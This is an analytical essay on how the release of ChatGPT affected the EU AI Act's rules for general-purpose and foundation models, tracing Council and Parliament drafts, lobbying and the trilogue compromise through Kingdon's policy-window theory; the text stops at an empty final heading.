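# ChatGPT and the Foundation-Model Rules in the EU AI Act: A Lesson in Preparing Policy Proposals

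## Background: the 2021 draft of the AI Act and Kingdon's theory of policy windows

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Council and the European Parliament, were still working on it when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a version with new duties for the makers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks. ChatGPT runs on such a model. A revised form of those duties became law in 2024 as rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can perform many tasks and go into many products. People who plan careers in AI governance often conclude from this that proposals should be written before the event, because there is no time afterwards. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*,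 a LessWrong post that takes its name from the economist's remark about crises and the ideas "lying around", gives the same advice in general form, recommending that advocates wait for a crisis and then point to "a binder of policy proposals". How far the AI Act supports that advice depends on what the 2021 draft left out and how a policy window works.

### How the EU makes a regulation

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose one. The proposal then goes to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to Parliament, which EU citizens elect. Each works on the text separately.

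In the Council, national officials go through the draft article by article. The presidency, which passes to a different member state every six months, circulates compromise texts until enough governments agree. The ministers then adopt a negotiating position, called the "general approach". In Parliament, one or more committees take charge of the bill, and each names one of its members as rapporteur to lead the work. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Rapporteurs write a draft report, other members propose amendments, the political groups bargain over them, and the whole Parliament votes on the result. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet behind closed doors, in "trilogues", to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must each approve before it becomes law.

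An outsider who wants to change a bill therefore has several chances, each worse than the last. While the Council's officials or a parliamentary committee are still drafting, a new article needs only one interested government or a handful of members to propose it. In trilogue, the negotiators mostly look for compromises between two finished positions, so an idea that appears in neither is unlikely to be adopted. After the political agreement, the remaining work is mostly technical drafting. The dates for the AI Act, most of them taken from *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), show where the bill stood when ChatGPT came out.

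| Date | Event | Room for change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | Wide, in both Council and Parliament |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Six days left in the Council; wide in Parliament |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach | Wide in Parliament only |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Bargaining in trilogue |
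| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | Technical drafting |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text, 523 votes to 46 | Legal and linguistic corrections |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves it | None without a new law |

Parliament unintentionally fell behind the Council in its work on the AI Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 agreement, treats the delay as an advantage because it gave members time to take account of new developments that came just too late for the Council's text. If Parliament had kept pace with the Council, rules prompted by ChatGPT could not realistically have been introduced before the trilogue.

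### The April 2021 draft: rules for uses

The Commission's draft regulated AI by the risks of its use and left the underlying technology alone, a principle described by Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The draft had four levels. It banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, those whose intended use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Some other systems, including chatbots, only had to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they were dealing with a machine. All other systems faced no new obligations. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, this estimate was meant to answer the charge of overregulating a young market.

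The draft was modeled on European product safety law. A manufacturer who sells a machine in the EU has to show that it is safe for its intended purpose, and the draft put the "provider" of an AI system, the company that places it on the market under its own name, in the manufacturer's position. The system's intended purpose determined its risk level, which in turn determined the duties that applied.

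The draft listed recruitment as a high-risk use, which covered software that screens CVs to rank job applicants. Before selling such software, a company would have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy. A company selling a spam filter would have to do none of this, even if the two products used much the same statistical methods. The scheme is sensible for AI that does one job, because the company that trains the model usually knows what the model is for and can test it for that use.

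Suppose that a second company trains a large language model on text from across the internet and rents out access to it. Customers use it to translate, write code, draft letters, summarise case files and, in some offices, sort CVs. General-purpose AI like this by definition has no single intended purpose, so, as Gstrein and colleagues point out, it is hard to assign to any one risk level. Under the 2021 draft, the developer of the language model had no high-risk product to certify. If the CV company built its screening tool on that model, the CV company became the provider of a high-risk system and owed all the duties, including those on training data it had never seen and could not change.

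The draft did mention suppliers in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. The recital listed sellers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties who "should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users", but a recital creates no duty of its own. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes this limited treatment of suppliers to the kind of AI the Commission had in mind, mostly narrow models trained for tasks such as classifying images. The Commission assumed that the provider of a high-risk system would obtain whatever information it needed from its suppliers. That is plausible when a firm commissions an image classifier from a contractor, but much less so when a small recruitment firm rents a model from one of the world's largest technology companies.

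A flaw in a language model can also do wider harm than a flaw in a CV tool, which affects only the applicants it screens. The model's flaw can pass into every product built on it, and Uuk notes that one model can underpin thousands of applications. Calling every general model high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would have conflicted with the rest of the draft. It would have put the strictest requirements on models used mostly for tasks like writing emails, and the estimate of 5 to 15 percent would have meant little. Closing the gap required a new kind of rule. Some organisations had pointed out the gap as early as August 2021, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, where Uuk works.

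### Kingdon's three streams

Accounts of what happened next usually borrow their terms from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects get a government's attention while others, no less serious, do not. His evidence came from repeated interviews with people in and around the US federal government, most of whom worked on health or transport. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* puts the number of participants at more than 240.

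Kingdon's theory adapts the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described how universities and similar organisations make decisions. People there have favourite solutions and look for problems to attach them to. Kingdon argued that government works in much the same way, contrary to the ordinary picture in which a problem appears, officials look for solutions and politicians choose the best. In his account, three processes run side by side, mostly by their own rules.

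In the problem stream, conditions compete for attention. A condition, such as language models sometimes inventing facts, becomes a problem only when people in power come to believe they should do something about it. Changes in statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a sudden event such as an accident can convince them.

In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often with no particular crisis in mind. They include civil servants, researchers, parliamentary staff and lobbyists who follow one field for years. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup" that collide and recombine. Most ideas fade. The survivors go through a long "softening up", in which their backers publish papers, give testimony, introduce bills that fail and discuss the idea informally, then revise it and propose it again. They do this so that the specialist community is already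 used to the idea when a minister asks for options.

The political stream includes elections, changes of government, pressure from organised interests and what Kingdon called the national mood. The national mood is the public's general disposition as politicians perceive it, which may differ from what opinion polls show.

*Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle* (Bandau, 2021) quotes Kingdon's criteria for whether a proposal survives in the policy stream. The proposal has to be technically feasible, which means that officials can see how it would work and that it does not conflict with existing law. It has to fit the values of specialists in the field. It also has to satisfy constraints that its backers expect it to face later, namely a tolerable cost, public acceptance, and elected politicians who might be willing to adopt it. To meet these criteria, a rule for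 foundation models would have had to make clear to regulators which models it covered, suit a law that its supporters had defended as proportionate to risk, and be acceptable to governments with AI start-ups of their own. Bandau adds that the criteria can conflict, so a change that makes a proposal more popular may also make it more expensive or harder to carry out. Preparing a proposal in Kingdon's sense therefore takes more than drafting a document, since most of the work lies in settling such conflicts with the people who will have to live with the result.

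### How windows open and close

Kingdon defines a policy window as an opportunity for advocates "to push their pet solutions, or to push attention to their special problems". It opens in the problem stream, when an event or a worsening statistic makes an issue pressing, or in the political stream, as when a new government takes office. A good new idea does not open a window, so even specialists who have prepared for years must wait for an event or an election.

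Policy windows are short. Kingdon argued that they can close when people feel they have dealt with the problem, when a first attempt fails and nobody wants to spend more effort on it, when the event that opened the window drops out of the news, or when sympathetic officials leave their posts. A window can also close because no workable alternative is ready, which is the theory's strongest support for preparing proposals in advance.

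Someone also has to join the streams. Kingdon calls these people policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who invest time, energy, reputation or money in a proposal they want adopted. They may work in a ministry, a parliament, a company or a charity. They argue for the proposal and broker agreement on it by finding out who objects to what and who might trade concessions. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, explain that the streams can be joined because policymakers have little time and often no settled view of what they want, and because one event allows several readings. Their example is COVID-19, which was a question of public health but also of civil rights and the economy. A politician in early 2023 could likewise have seen ChatGPT as a matter of copyright, disinformation, jobs or safety, and each reading favours a different law. Cairney (2018), in *Three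 habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, reduces the work to framing the problem, having a solution ready, and using the moment when policymakers have both motive and opportunity to choose it. The career lesson drawn from the AI Act usually includes only the second habit, having a solution ready.

One weakness of the theory is that a single success cannot show how much a proposal's readiness contributed. Reviews cited in Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40* found 645 journal articles that applied the theory between 2000 and 2022, and the great majority of applications are case studies. Looking back on a law that passed, one can nearly always find a window, a ready proposal and an entrepreneur, but proposals that were just as ready and went nowhere are harder to see. The core claim, as Zohlnhöfer and Herweg accordingly state it, is that a change in the agenda becomes *more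 likely* if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes.

### Agenda windows and decision windows

Kingdon wrote about how subjects reach the agenda in Washington. His theory largely left out what happens to a bill once it is on the agenda, as well as parliaments in which disciplined parties play a large role. In 2015 Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer extended the theory to cover both by having the streams join in two rounds instead of one.

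In the first round, which follows Kingdon, a problem or a political change opens an agenda window, and an entrepreneur uses it to get a proposal taken seriously. The support of one influential politician is enough at this point. If the entrepreneur succeeds, a second window opens, the decision window, in which politicians can settle or change the details of the bill. In Bandau's account of the model, this window opens when a worked-out proposal reaches the government's decision agenda. The task is then to find a majority, and the central role passes from the expert who developed the idea to the "political entrepreneur", someone in an elected leadership position who can offer concessions and put together package deals.

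Herweg later applied the two rounds to the EU in a study of the third natural gas directive, negotiated between 2003 and 2009. In Herweg's account, the agenda window opened when a new Commission took office with the internal energy market among its priorities, and policymakers were already trading concessions while the Commission was still drafting. Some parts of the theory are harder to apply to the EU. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg admit, for example, that it is unclear whether anything like a European mood exists alongside the 27 national ones.

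When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI Act was well into the second round. The bill had been before the Council and Parliament for nineteen months and had rapporteurs, a timetable and a long list of amendments. Nobody needed to persuade Brussels to legislate on AI. ChatGPT changed what politicians thought the bill had to deal with while they could still amend it. This does not fit the 2015 model exactly, because in that model an outside shock does not open a decision window, and this one had been open since the Commission sent over its draft. For the narrower question of foundation models, which had so far interested mainly specialists, ChatGPT worked more like a small agenda window within the larger decision window. That is a loose use of the theory, but it shows that an advocate in early 2023 needed wording that could go into an existing bill and members of Parliament willing to bargain for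 it.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" broadly, for crises and disasters but also for powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or revealing the possibility of greater future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. An oil spill meets all of these criteria. ChatGPT was certainly sudden, and legislators discovered it when everyone else did; Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. But it was a product launch rather than an accident, most of its users liked it, and the harms people feared from it lay largely in the future and in no one place. It fits Birkland's definition only if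 possible future harms count, and someone then has to make the case for what those harms are, which takes less explaining after an oil spill.

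## Proposals on general-purpose AI made before ChatGPT

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, people in Brussels had been arguing for more than a year about what the AI Act should require of companies that make general-purpose AI. Some of their proposals were fully drafted as numbered articles for the bill, and the member states' ambassadors had already agreed on one set.

### The first warnings and the Slovenian text

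The Future of Life Institute made an early proposal in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), which it submitted that August to the Commission's public consultation on the draft. Uuk recalls that the institute and other respondents warned of models that cut across the draft's high-risk categories. The institute also told *Wired* that leaving such systems out would "allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny", a remark that Jones (2022) repeated in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*. When Brakel and Uuk invited questions from the public in *AMA* in January 2022, they were the institute's whole EU team and were hiring a third person.

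Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, collected written comments from 18 member states and drafted a partial compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft contained a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. National officials discussed the draft on 30 November 2021, exactly a year before ChatGPT was released.

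Later accounts disagree about this article. Uuk credits Slovenia with suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* both treat the article as an exclusion, and its wording supports that reading. Under the first paragraph, selling or using a general-purpose system did not in itself bring that system under the Act. Under the next two, anyone who offered the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became the provider. The original developer would therefore have owed no high-risk duties unless it sold the system for such a purpose itself. The Commission's draft already had much the same effect, but Slovenia made it explicit. The presidency explained in a Council of the EU progress report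 (2021) that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether the final product complies.

Uuk's reading is still right in one respect, since general-purpose AI now had its own title in the bill. The progress report also left the division of duties open, noting that several member states thought it might need to be reconsidered. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the change a "double-edged sword". It argued that the change weakened the Act, but that a separate article also made it possible to write requirements for general-purpose systems without burdening all other low-risk AI.

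### Parliament in the spring of 2022

On 21 March 2022, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), spoke by video link at a Parliament hearing on the bill. The *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that his main request was that general-purpose AI should have to comply with Article 15, the bill's requirement on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Otherwise, he argued, liability would shift from the American or Chinese firms that owned the systems to the European companies that used them. This argument gave members a reason to support the change even if they had no interest in the long-term risks of AI.

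Other witnesses made related arguments. Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers are responsible even when they do not know how a buyer will use them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it made sense to check accuracy and fairness once, at the large vendor, instead of at many smaller European firms.

Writing in the institute's own newsletter, Jones describes "broad agreement" among the speakers and the rapporteurs, but some of that agreement was loose. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, wanted organisations that *use* high-risk AI to publish an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights before each use. Rules for developers would not have met that demand. Tudorache wanted an Act with "as few exclusions as possible", which was encouraging for Tegmark but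 did not commit Tudorache to any particular wording. The hearing did, however, put the argument to the people who would later lead the drafting in Parliament.

In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* proposed a definition of general-purpose AI and three new articles, 4a to 4c. Under Article 4a, developers would have to comply fully with Article 15 and "to the fullest extent possible" with the other high-risk requirements. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, check regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. Article 4b would require an outside body to assess each system before it went on sale, and Article 4c set out when a company further down the supply chain would also become a provider. To show how one flaw could spread to many products, the institute cited a general-purpose system in which researchers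 had found anti-Muslim bias that could end up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots.

Members of Parliament were already working on the subject. The institute credited Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, with an earlier version of its first recommendation, which appeared in his draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee. It credited the industry committee with a version of its proposal that the planned AI Board monitor technological developments. Another amendment under discussion in 2022 would have classified AI as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. This would have covered much of what ChatGPT later produced.

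That spring the institute also held a workshop for parliamentary assistants, who prepare much of their members' work on amendments. It held the workshop with Lilian Edwards, a law professor then with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. According to Jones, Uuk explained general-purpose AI to the assistants and presented concrete proposals for regulating it. In May the Future of Life Institute published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which contained another set of draft articles.

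### The French text of May 2022

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed Slovenia's approach. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and inserted Articles 4a to 4c. Under the draft, any general-purpose system that *might* be used as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and technical documentation, and those in Article 15.

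The French drafters also had to deal with the bill's dependence on "intended purpose", which general-purpose AI lacked. Article 4b solved this by having developers read any mention of the intended purpose in a requirement as the system's possible high-risk uses. A language model's developer would thus have had to consider hiring as a possible use even if it had never marketed the model to employers.

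The Future of Life Institute celebrated the French text under the headline "France backs major FLI position". Its newsletter cited a report by Clothilde Goujard of Politico that the presidency meant to regulate the "brain" of AI systems. The institute had asked for this kind of rule since 2021, and the French list included the article Tegmark had named. It is harder to establish how much the institute influenced the text. Its definition of general-purpose AI gives the same examples in the same order as the Slovenian recital of November 2021, from image recognition to translation, so the institute probably took that wording from the Council. The matching article numbers are also weak evidence of influence, because the published copy of the March recommendations is a second version from August 2022, three months after the French text. France said it wanted to divide responsibility fairly between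 the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build on them. The institute was at least one of several voices calling for such rules.

### The companies' case

The largest developers wanted the duties to stay with whoever used AI for a high-risk purpose. DataEthics' *Corporate Europe* quotes Microsoft's view that there was "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. BSA, a software industry association partly funded by Microsoft, warned that the rules would hamper innovation. Allied for Startups, which received funding from Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, warned of harm to European start-ups. Industry associations put their objections in a joint statement on 27 September 2022, between two meetings at which national officials discussed a new Council draft.

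OpenAI was new to this debate. Three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, according to documents obtained by Perrigo (2023), a reporter for *Time*. They worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

OpenAI set out its views in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials in September. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, but it conceded that customers could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. It described its own safeguards, such as a ban on generating images of specific individuals, and suggested that they were a reason not to apply the high-risk label. It opposed the amendment on text and images that could pass for human work,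 and preferred to rely on the bill's transparency rules. It also wanted exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review, and permission to update a system for safety reasons without a long new assessment.

OpenAI's position was close to the Commission's original principle that risk depends on use, but it left firms that rent a model responsible for flaws they could not fix. OpenAI's safeguards were voluntary, so they did not solve this problem. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the company's message amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

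Leufer also noticed that the bill later gained an exception for AI that assists human decisions, much as OpenAI had wanted. The Council's final text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The timing suggests that the white paper may have led to the exception, but does not show that it did.

### Article 4b in the Council's general approach

The Czech presidency, which followed the French in July 2022, kept Articles 4a to 4c but changed how they worked. Its final version is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

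| | Future of Life Institute | French text, May 2022 | Czech text, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements | Article 15 in full, the rest as far as possible | A fixed list, including Article 15 | All of them, as adapted by the Commission |
| Start | With the Act | With the Act | Once the Commission's implementing act applies |
| Assessment | Outside body | Developer's own check | Developer's own check |
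| Way out for developers | None | Ruling out high-risk uses in good faith; exemption for small and medium-sized firms | Ruling out *all* high-risk uses in good faith; exemption for small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies |

An implementing act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a law has passed. Under the procedure chosen here, a committee of national officials, but not Parliament, votes on the Commission's draft. The Commission would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to specify how each high-risk requirement applied to general-purpose AI, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Until those rules took effect, developers would not have had to meet the requirements, but they would still have had to give companies building high-risk products on their systems the information needed to comply.

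The Council explained that the arrangement would take account of technical feasibility and leave member states the "final say". The arrangement also let governments agree that developers should have duties without agreeing on what those duties were. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* counted the postponement as a success for Big Tech's lobbying. The German industry association Bitkom (2022) also opposed the postponement, arguing that a question with such consequences for companies should be settled in the legislative process.

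Article 4c exempted developers from Article 4b's duties if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information, so on paper a few lines in the terms of use could be enough. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, however, and it did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A company that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it. A strict reading of the condition on misuse would have disqualified almost any popular language model, since its developer could expect some customers to use it to sort CVs, while a lenient reading would have left Article 4b with little to regulate. The effect would have depended largely on how regulators read the condition, but this version did not become law.

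The definition of general-purpose AI was also a problem. In a brief dated 24 November 2022, Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, observed that the debate centred on frontier systems such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, but the proposed definitions also covered many ordinary pre-trained models sold through cloud services, such as those that detect objects in images. Mozilla also worried that the compliance burden could still fall on smaller firms adapting the systems.

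### When the Council settled its text

ChatGPT did not influence these provisions. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* traces the general-purpose provisions, including the implementing act, to a Czech draft of late September 2022. It describes them as unchanged since then, but the Council of the EU (2022) listed a few small edits in notes on a later draft, such as a clarification that general-purpose developers could join regulatory "sandboxes", supervised schemes for testing new AI. These edits left the deferral in place.

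National officials held their last discussion of the draft on 8 November. The member states' ambassadors examined the final version on 18 November and unanimously agreed to send it to the ministers "without any changes". OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. When the ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December, the Council of the EU press release described the provisions on general-purpose AI in almost the same words as the ambassadors' note.

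Some accounts place the Council's proposal after ChatGPT's launch because they go by the date of formal adoption. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) dates it "just after the launch of ChatGPT", and Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes the Council as a week away from finalising its draft when ChatGPT appeared. In theory the ministers could have reopened the text in that week, but only by undoing a unanimous agreement reached after nineteen months of work. Parliament still had time because its lead committees did not plan to vote until the first quarter of 2023.

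## How Parliament wrote the foundation-model rules, and what became law

ChatGPT did not change Parliament's plans straight away. In February 2023, more than two months after its release, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was "not going to be covered" in any depth. By the end of April, he and his colleagues had agreed on rules for the models behind it. Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed this change in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, using interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that members were already debating general-purpose AI heavily in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

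### From the March draft to the June vote

In March the rapporteurs suggested that AI able to write complex text without human oversight should count as high-risk. Their suggestion was close to the 2022 amendment that OpenAI had opposed in its white paper. Axel Voss objected that the rapporteurs' suggestion "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", and it was dropped.

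Tudorache and Benifei had more success with another proposal, presented on 14 March, which set out duties for the makers of general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) described it the next day. Developers would have to submit to outside audits of a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces a given output). They would also have to deal with bias in their training data and document any risks they could not remove.

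Lobbyists responded quickly. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI showed her what ChatGPT could do and asked for "flexibility".

Researchers wanted developers to be held responsible instead. In April the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a brief with more than 50 signatories. They argued that companies using a model cannot properly fix risks that arise in its development, and that developers should not escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The second point applied directly to the Council's text, which exempted developers that excluded high-risk uses in good faith. The signatories also wanted a definition broad enough to cover more than chatbots.

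The final drafting took 11 days. On 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They were responding in part to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. The members shared some of the letter's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements".

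On the same day, the rapporteurs proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material they had used for training. Some committee members had wanted to ban training on copyrighted material altogether, according to *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* in Lincoln Daily News. Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, which his colleagues thought too restrictive. Disclosure was the compromise, and by 27 April the political groups had a deal. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, welcomed it because it set transparency and quality requirements without classifying the models as high-risk.

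The lead committees approved the text on 11 May. Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The wording of Parliament's negotiating position suggests that much of the March proposal survived under a different name. In March the rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output". The later definition of a foundation model, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, uses the same phrases. Corporate Europe Observatory sees a larger change in these months, a retreat under pressure in which Parliament gave up high-risk requirements for all general-purpose AI and kept duties only for foundation models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights also found the result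 "much less broad" than the earlier work.

### ChatGPT and the other causes

The dates help to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, on 14 March, the same day the rapporteurs presented the duties they proposed, so GPT-4 can hardly have prompted those duties. The pause letter came out eight days later. Both probably made the subject more urgent, and the members cited the letter in April, but the core of the rules had already been written.

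One duty, the disclosure rule, arose from copyright disputes and entered the text only in April. The photo agency Getty Images was then suing over the use of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stable Diffusion came out before ChatGPT, so somebody might well have asked for such a rule even without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is still the most likely reason the rapporteurs changed their minds between February and mid-March. The timing does not fit perfectly, because ChatGPT was already hugely popular when Tudorache ruled out covering generative AI in depth. Public calls for regulation, including from the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, may have taken some weeks to influence the drafting.

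Parliament's slow timetable made the change possible. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that ChatGPT's rise had "brutally disrupted the debate" and caused delays. On 19 April a meeting called to confirm a political agreement turned into a technical discussion, and members postponed the vote.

Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have included rules on general-purpose AI, because the Council had adopted Article 4b and Parliament was debating the subject. Those rules would more likely have followed the Council's approach, which tied duties to high-risk uses and left the details to the Commission. Separate duties for models, regardless of their use, seem less likely without the events of early 2023.

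Two studies describe how public debate changed. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) combined computer analysis of language with a qualitative reading of EU policy documents and media articles. They studied how discussion of AI risk shifted around the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the consequences of risks that occur at scale. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that news coverage became more cautious, and even alarmist, after ChatGPT's release.

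Both findings fit the view that ChatGPT turned general-purpose AI into what Kingdon would call a problem, but neither shows that the debate changed what members wrote. The Act probably influenced the debate to some extent, since it gave people a reason to discuss AI risk.

### What Article 28b required

The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), set out the duties in a new Article 28b. They applied whether a developer sold its model separately, built it into a product, rented it out as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Before release, the developer of any foundation model had to:

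- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment or to democratic government under law, and document those that remained
- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and bias
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", roughly how readily people can correct the model
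- follow standards for saving energy, once these existed, and make consumption measurable
- write documentation that would let companies building on the model meet their own duties
- run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative AI also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

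Article 28b dropped the compulsory outside audits proposed in March. It mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so a developer could choose to do the testing itself. It also set no size threshold, so a university group giving away a small foundation model faced the same requirements as OpenAI. The requirements were demanding even for large firms. A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that developers largely did not comply with them and scored especially low on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

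### The trilogue

Parliament and the Council now had to reconcile the Council's Article 4b, which covered general-purpose *systems* that might have high-risk uses, with Parliament's Article 28b, which covered the underlying *models*. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) backed Parliament's text because that text gave most of the responsibility to the companies that build general-purpose AI.

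Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted lighter rules. Google asked in September for the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" to the Council's but wanted the references to independent experts removed. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles, laid out in four columns like the negotiators' working text.

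The more serious threat came from governments. Reuters' *Generative AI a stumbling block in EU legislation talks* (2023) reported that France persuaded Germany and Italy to support self-regulation for foundation models at a meeting of economy ministers in Rome on 30 October. Some negotiators had favoured stricter rules for models with more than 45 million users. The French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha opposed such tiers, and a source close to Mistral told Reuters that the company wanted hard rules for products, not for the underlying technology.

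Both firms had good access to their governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 high-level meetings between Aleph Alpha and the German government from June to November 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, sat on the French government's committee on generative AI. He argued that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models.

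Time was also short. If the negotiators failed to agree in December, Belgium would have a couple of months during its presidency to find a deal before the 2024 European elections, after which the bill might be shelved. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that six or seven weeks earlier, compromises had seemed to be emerging on all the main issues.

Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, proposed a compromise in a note on 28 November. All developers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document their models, inform companies building on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could seriously affect society as a whole, would have further duties. A model would fall into this category if its training had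 used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice that they helped draw up and the Commission approved. This probably made the compromise easier for France, Germany and Italy to accept. They did not get pure self-regulation, because a company that rejected the code still had to prove compliance another way. Spain also kept part of Article 4b, under which the Commission would adapt the high-risk requirements for some general-purpose systems, but that part did not reach the final Act.

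The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. They lowered the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. A group of computers performing 10^18 operations per second would pass 10^25 after about 116 days, but would need more than three years to pass 10^26. The negotiators also limited compulsory model evaluation to the systemic-risk category, and made the number of business users one of several factors the Commission could consider.

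Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted" apart from a few transparency duties. That is roughly right for models below the threshold, whose developers escaped Article 28b's duties to reduce risks and deal with biased data, but it overstates the exemption for the most capable models.

### Where the final rules came from

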